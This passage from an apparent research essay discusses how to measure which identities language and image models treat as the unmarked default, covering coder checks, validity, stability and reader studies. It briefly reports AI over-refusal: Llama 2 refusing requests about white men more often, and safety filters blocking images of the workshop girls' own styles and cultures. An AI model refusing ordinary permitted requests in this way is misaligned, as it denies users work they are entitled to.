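Later work has added more scores with similar names. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) also found that CLIP treats white as the default race, but it describes white as having "high markedness", the reverse of the linguists' usage. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines software that rewrites a user's request before passing it to an image generator. Its "Contextual Markedness Score" measures how much more the software elaborates when the request names a culture than when it names no country. Haspelmath's complaint about the many senses of "marked" applies to these scores too,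 so an evaluator should check what each one measures before comparing them.

### Checks on the coder

Researchers can avoid relying on a coder's assumptions by asking the model a follow-up question, such as "What is the surgeon's race?" The model may answer that the story doesn't specify it, which is correct but unhelpful. If forced to choose, it may name a race that had no influence on the story. Repeating the question many times, with and without the character's name in the text, would at least show how much the answer depends on the name.

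Asking for more of the story may work better. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a model continued a story about a nurse from several phrases. The nurse was almost always a woman named Sarah, whom the model paired with a man named Marcus. Even after "their partner," which doesn't specify anyone's gender, the model wrote about a man and a woman. "His partner" made the nurse a man, and most continuations gave him a female partner. The pairings reveal an assumption of straightness even if the word "straight" never appears.

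*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes a test for gender that doesn't require a story. A model reads "A person prepared a meal" and judges whether it follows that "He prepared a meal" or "She prepared a meal". Neither follows. If the model leans toward accepting "he" but not "she", it is treating "person" as male. The test is harder to apply to race, because the phrase "a white person" states the identity and so marks it.

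Another check is to use several independent coders and let them answer "can't tell". But their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since they might agree only because they all picture surgeons as white.

To find out how much the coders are assuming, the evaluator could mix in stories with known answers. The model would write these from prompts that name a race, and the evaluator would delete the racial labels. Suppose there are only two races, and the coders guess "white" for 95% of the stories about white characters, 60% of those about Black characters, and 85% of the stories from unspecified prompts (invented figures). Correcting for the coders' habits gives:

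estimated white share = (85 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60) ≈ 71%

The raw figure of 85% was too high because the coders often took Black characters to be white. If they had guessed "white" equally often for both known groups, the formula would have required dividing by zero, because the guesses would have reflected the coders' assumptions and contained no information about the characters' race.

The correction assumes that a model writes Black characters the same way whether or not the prompt names their race. The results of *Marked Personas* make that doubtful, because naming a race tends to bring in stereotyped details. These details probably make the known stories easier to identify, so the true white share could be lower than 71%.

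### Does the test measure the norm?

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science standards to measurements of computer systems. They distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the procedure researchers use to measure it. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a construct, and income is one rough way to measure it. A procedure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid to the extent that the results mean what researchers take them to mean.

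One of their examples shows how a measure that captures only part of a construct can mislead. Some American health-care programs chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care. But costs depend on access to care as well as need, and in one such system only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Frequency is related to the norm and easy to count, but it could mislead in a similar way, since the surgeon example shows that a common identity can still be marked.

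The other signs improve on frequency, but none of them measures power, which is part of Lorde's definition. For example, right-handed characters are presumably the most common, and stories seldom mention which hand they use and don't have to explain it. The test would therefore identify right-handedness as a standard, though few people would call it a source of power. To find a norm in Lorde's sense, an evaluator also needs to measure who has the stronger position, for instance with the subordination ratio. Even if seven attributes each passed the test, that wouldn't show that they occur together.

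Refusal rates fail as a sign of the norm for a different reason. Llama 2 refused requests about white men more often than requests about Black men, possibly because people rarely specify that a man is white. If that explanation is right, an identity can cause more refusals because it is unmarked, so both low and high refusal rates could count as signs of the norm. Refusals therefore don't belong in the test, but evaluators should still report them because they harm users directly.

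Resemblance has a milder form of the same weakness, because naming an unmarked identity changes the text. Ostrow and Lopez collected the keywords that models associated with various groups. LLaMA's most frequent keywords for heterosexual people included "normal" and "mainstream". These words link heterosexuality directly to the norm, but an ordinary story about a straight couple would be unlikely to call them normal. The default story could therefore differ from one about a couple explicitly identified as heterosexual, even if both couples are straight.

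### Agreement and stability

If the remaining four signs measure the same thing, they should mostly agree. Existing studies allow only a partial check:

| Sign | Young | White | Heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yes | Depends on the prompt | Yes in most older models |
| Mention | No comparison by age | Yes in CLIP, unknown in stories | Unknown |
| Resemblance | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
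| Explanation | Yes, in examples | Yes, in examples | Yes, in one story |

The evidence is strongest for age. In addition to the age lean, Sojib and colleagues calculated where the neutral characters' median age fell between the young-adult median (0%) and the older-adult median (100%). The average was 23%, and all 22 topics were below the halfway point. Those topics included current politics, the only one for which the age lean pointed toward older adults, so the two measures agree well but are not interchangeable.

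Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. A count based on names and a count by a language model might both classify Sarah as white because both rely on the same association. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges. Zheng and colleagues and Sojib and colleagues both used a model in this way, as the coder. A coder trained on much the same text as the model that wrote the stories may have learned the same defaults.

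Stability is easier to test. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change that reflects the measure more than his teaching. A test on stories would have the same problem if its result changed when an evaluator reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

In an early check with one DeepSeek model, Zheng and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.023 between two wordings of their prompts, and 0.133 between English and Chinese. Small changes in wording therefore seem manageable, at least for frequency. But results for the other signs may depend more on the prompt's format. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, for example, names and interviews led to fewer stereotyped descriptions than labels did.

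Differences between languages or models don't necessarily count against the test, because the norm may differ too. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about height. Adults get shorter with age, so a lower measurement later in life doesn't have to mean the ruler is faulty.

By these standards, the test is usable when reported as four separate results for a given attribute, model and language, along with the assumptions behind each. Adding them into one score would be a mistake because a high frequency could cancel out a large mention asymmetry, and the women surgeons would look like the unmarked standard.

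### "That is not me"

A follower of Lorde could object to using a checklist at all, because in her speech people know the norm by recognizing that they don't fit it. A checklist hands that judgment to an evaluator, who may fit the norm closely and never have had reason to notice it. The evaluator also chooses which attributes to count, and may leave out a difference that matters a great deal to some readers.

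This is a good objection to using the checklist alone, but readers' recognition can itself be evidence. Researchers could give people stories from unspecified prompts and first ask them to describe whom they pictured, then ask whether the character could be someone like them and what in the story made them think so. If 70% of Black readers and 30% of white readers answered "not me" (invented figures), the 40-point gap would be a finding even if no story mentioned race, and nobody would have to decide what race the characters were. Chien and Danks likewise consider it essential to involve members of affected communities in identifying representational harms.

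A youth workshop shows one way to collect such evidence, although it concerned images. In *Grillz on a hijabi*, Solyst, Fong and colleagues (2025) worked with five Black girls aged 14 to 18 at a community center in the Pacific Northwest. (Grillz are decorative covers for the teeth, and a hijabi is a woman who wears a hijab.) The researchers recruited Black girls, and all five who enrolled happened to be Muslim.

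Over three days, the girls designed fashion collections, mainly with ChatGPT 4o. They began by drawing and describing their own style, then asked image generators to reproduce it. On worksheets, they wrote down each prompt, whether they liked the picture, and why. Later they invented new styles, such as one girl's "Fruitcore Scholar", and compared the generated pictures with collages they had made. The worksheets therefore recorded where a picture failed to match what a girl had in mind, with her explanation. Solyst and colleagues report that the girls ran into biased models, and into malfunctioning safety systems that blocked pictures reflecting their ideas, bodies and cultures.

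The workshop had too few participants (five) to show how common these failures are, and it had no comparison group. It also opened with examples of biased AI, which may have made the girls quicker to notice bias. But their combination of interests and identities would be hard to anticipate in a checklist. An evaluator who counted Black characters and Muslim characters separately would probably not think to ask for a hijabi wearing grillz.

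Recognition can also be wrong. Lorde complained that people notice one way they differ from the norm and overlook others, so a reader may object to a character's race and miss that everyone in the story is young. Readers may also accept a stereotype because it is familiar. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of chatbots that play companions of a stated race, describes a tension between affirming what users expect of such a character and avoiding harm to the group it represents. Researchers should treat readers' answers as one more result in the profile and report them by group instead of averaging them.

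### What the idea adds to an audit of defaults

Much of this test comes from linguistics, and an evaluator could calculate mention asymmetry without knowing Lorde's work. Markedness already gives a reason to look beyond frequency, since a developer could raise the share of women among the surgeons in a model's stories while the stories still mentioned that they were women.

Part of Lorde's own contribution is her list, which includes thinness and financial security, two attributes that audits rarely or never measure, and combines all seven attributes in one person. She also insists that the norm carries power, which gives evaluators a reason to check who makes the decisions in a story as well as who appears in it. She treats the people outside the norm as the ones who can recognize it, so an evaluation based on her idea should include readers from the groups the stories leave out.
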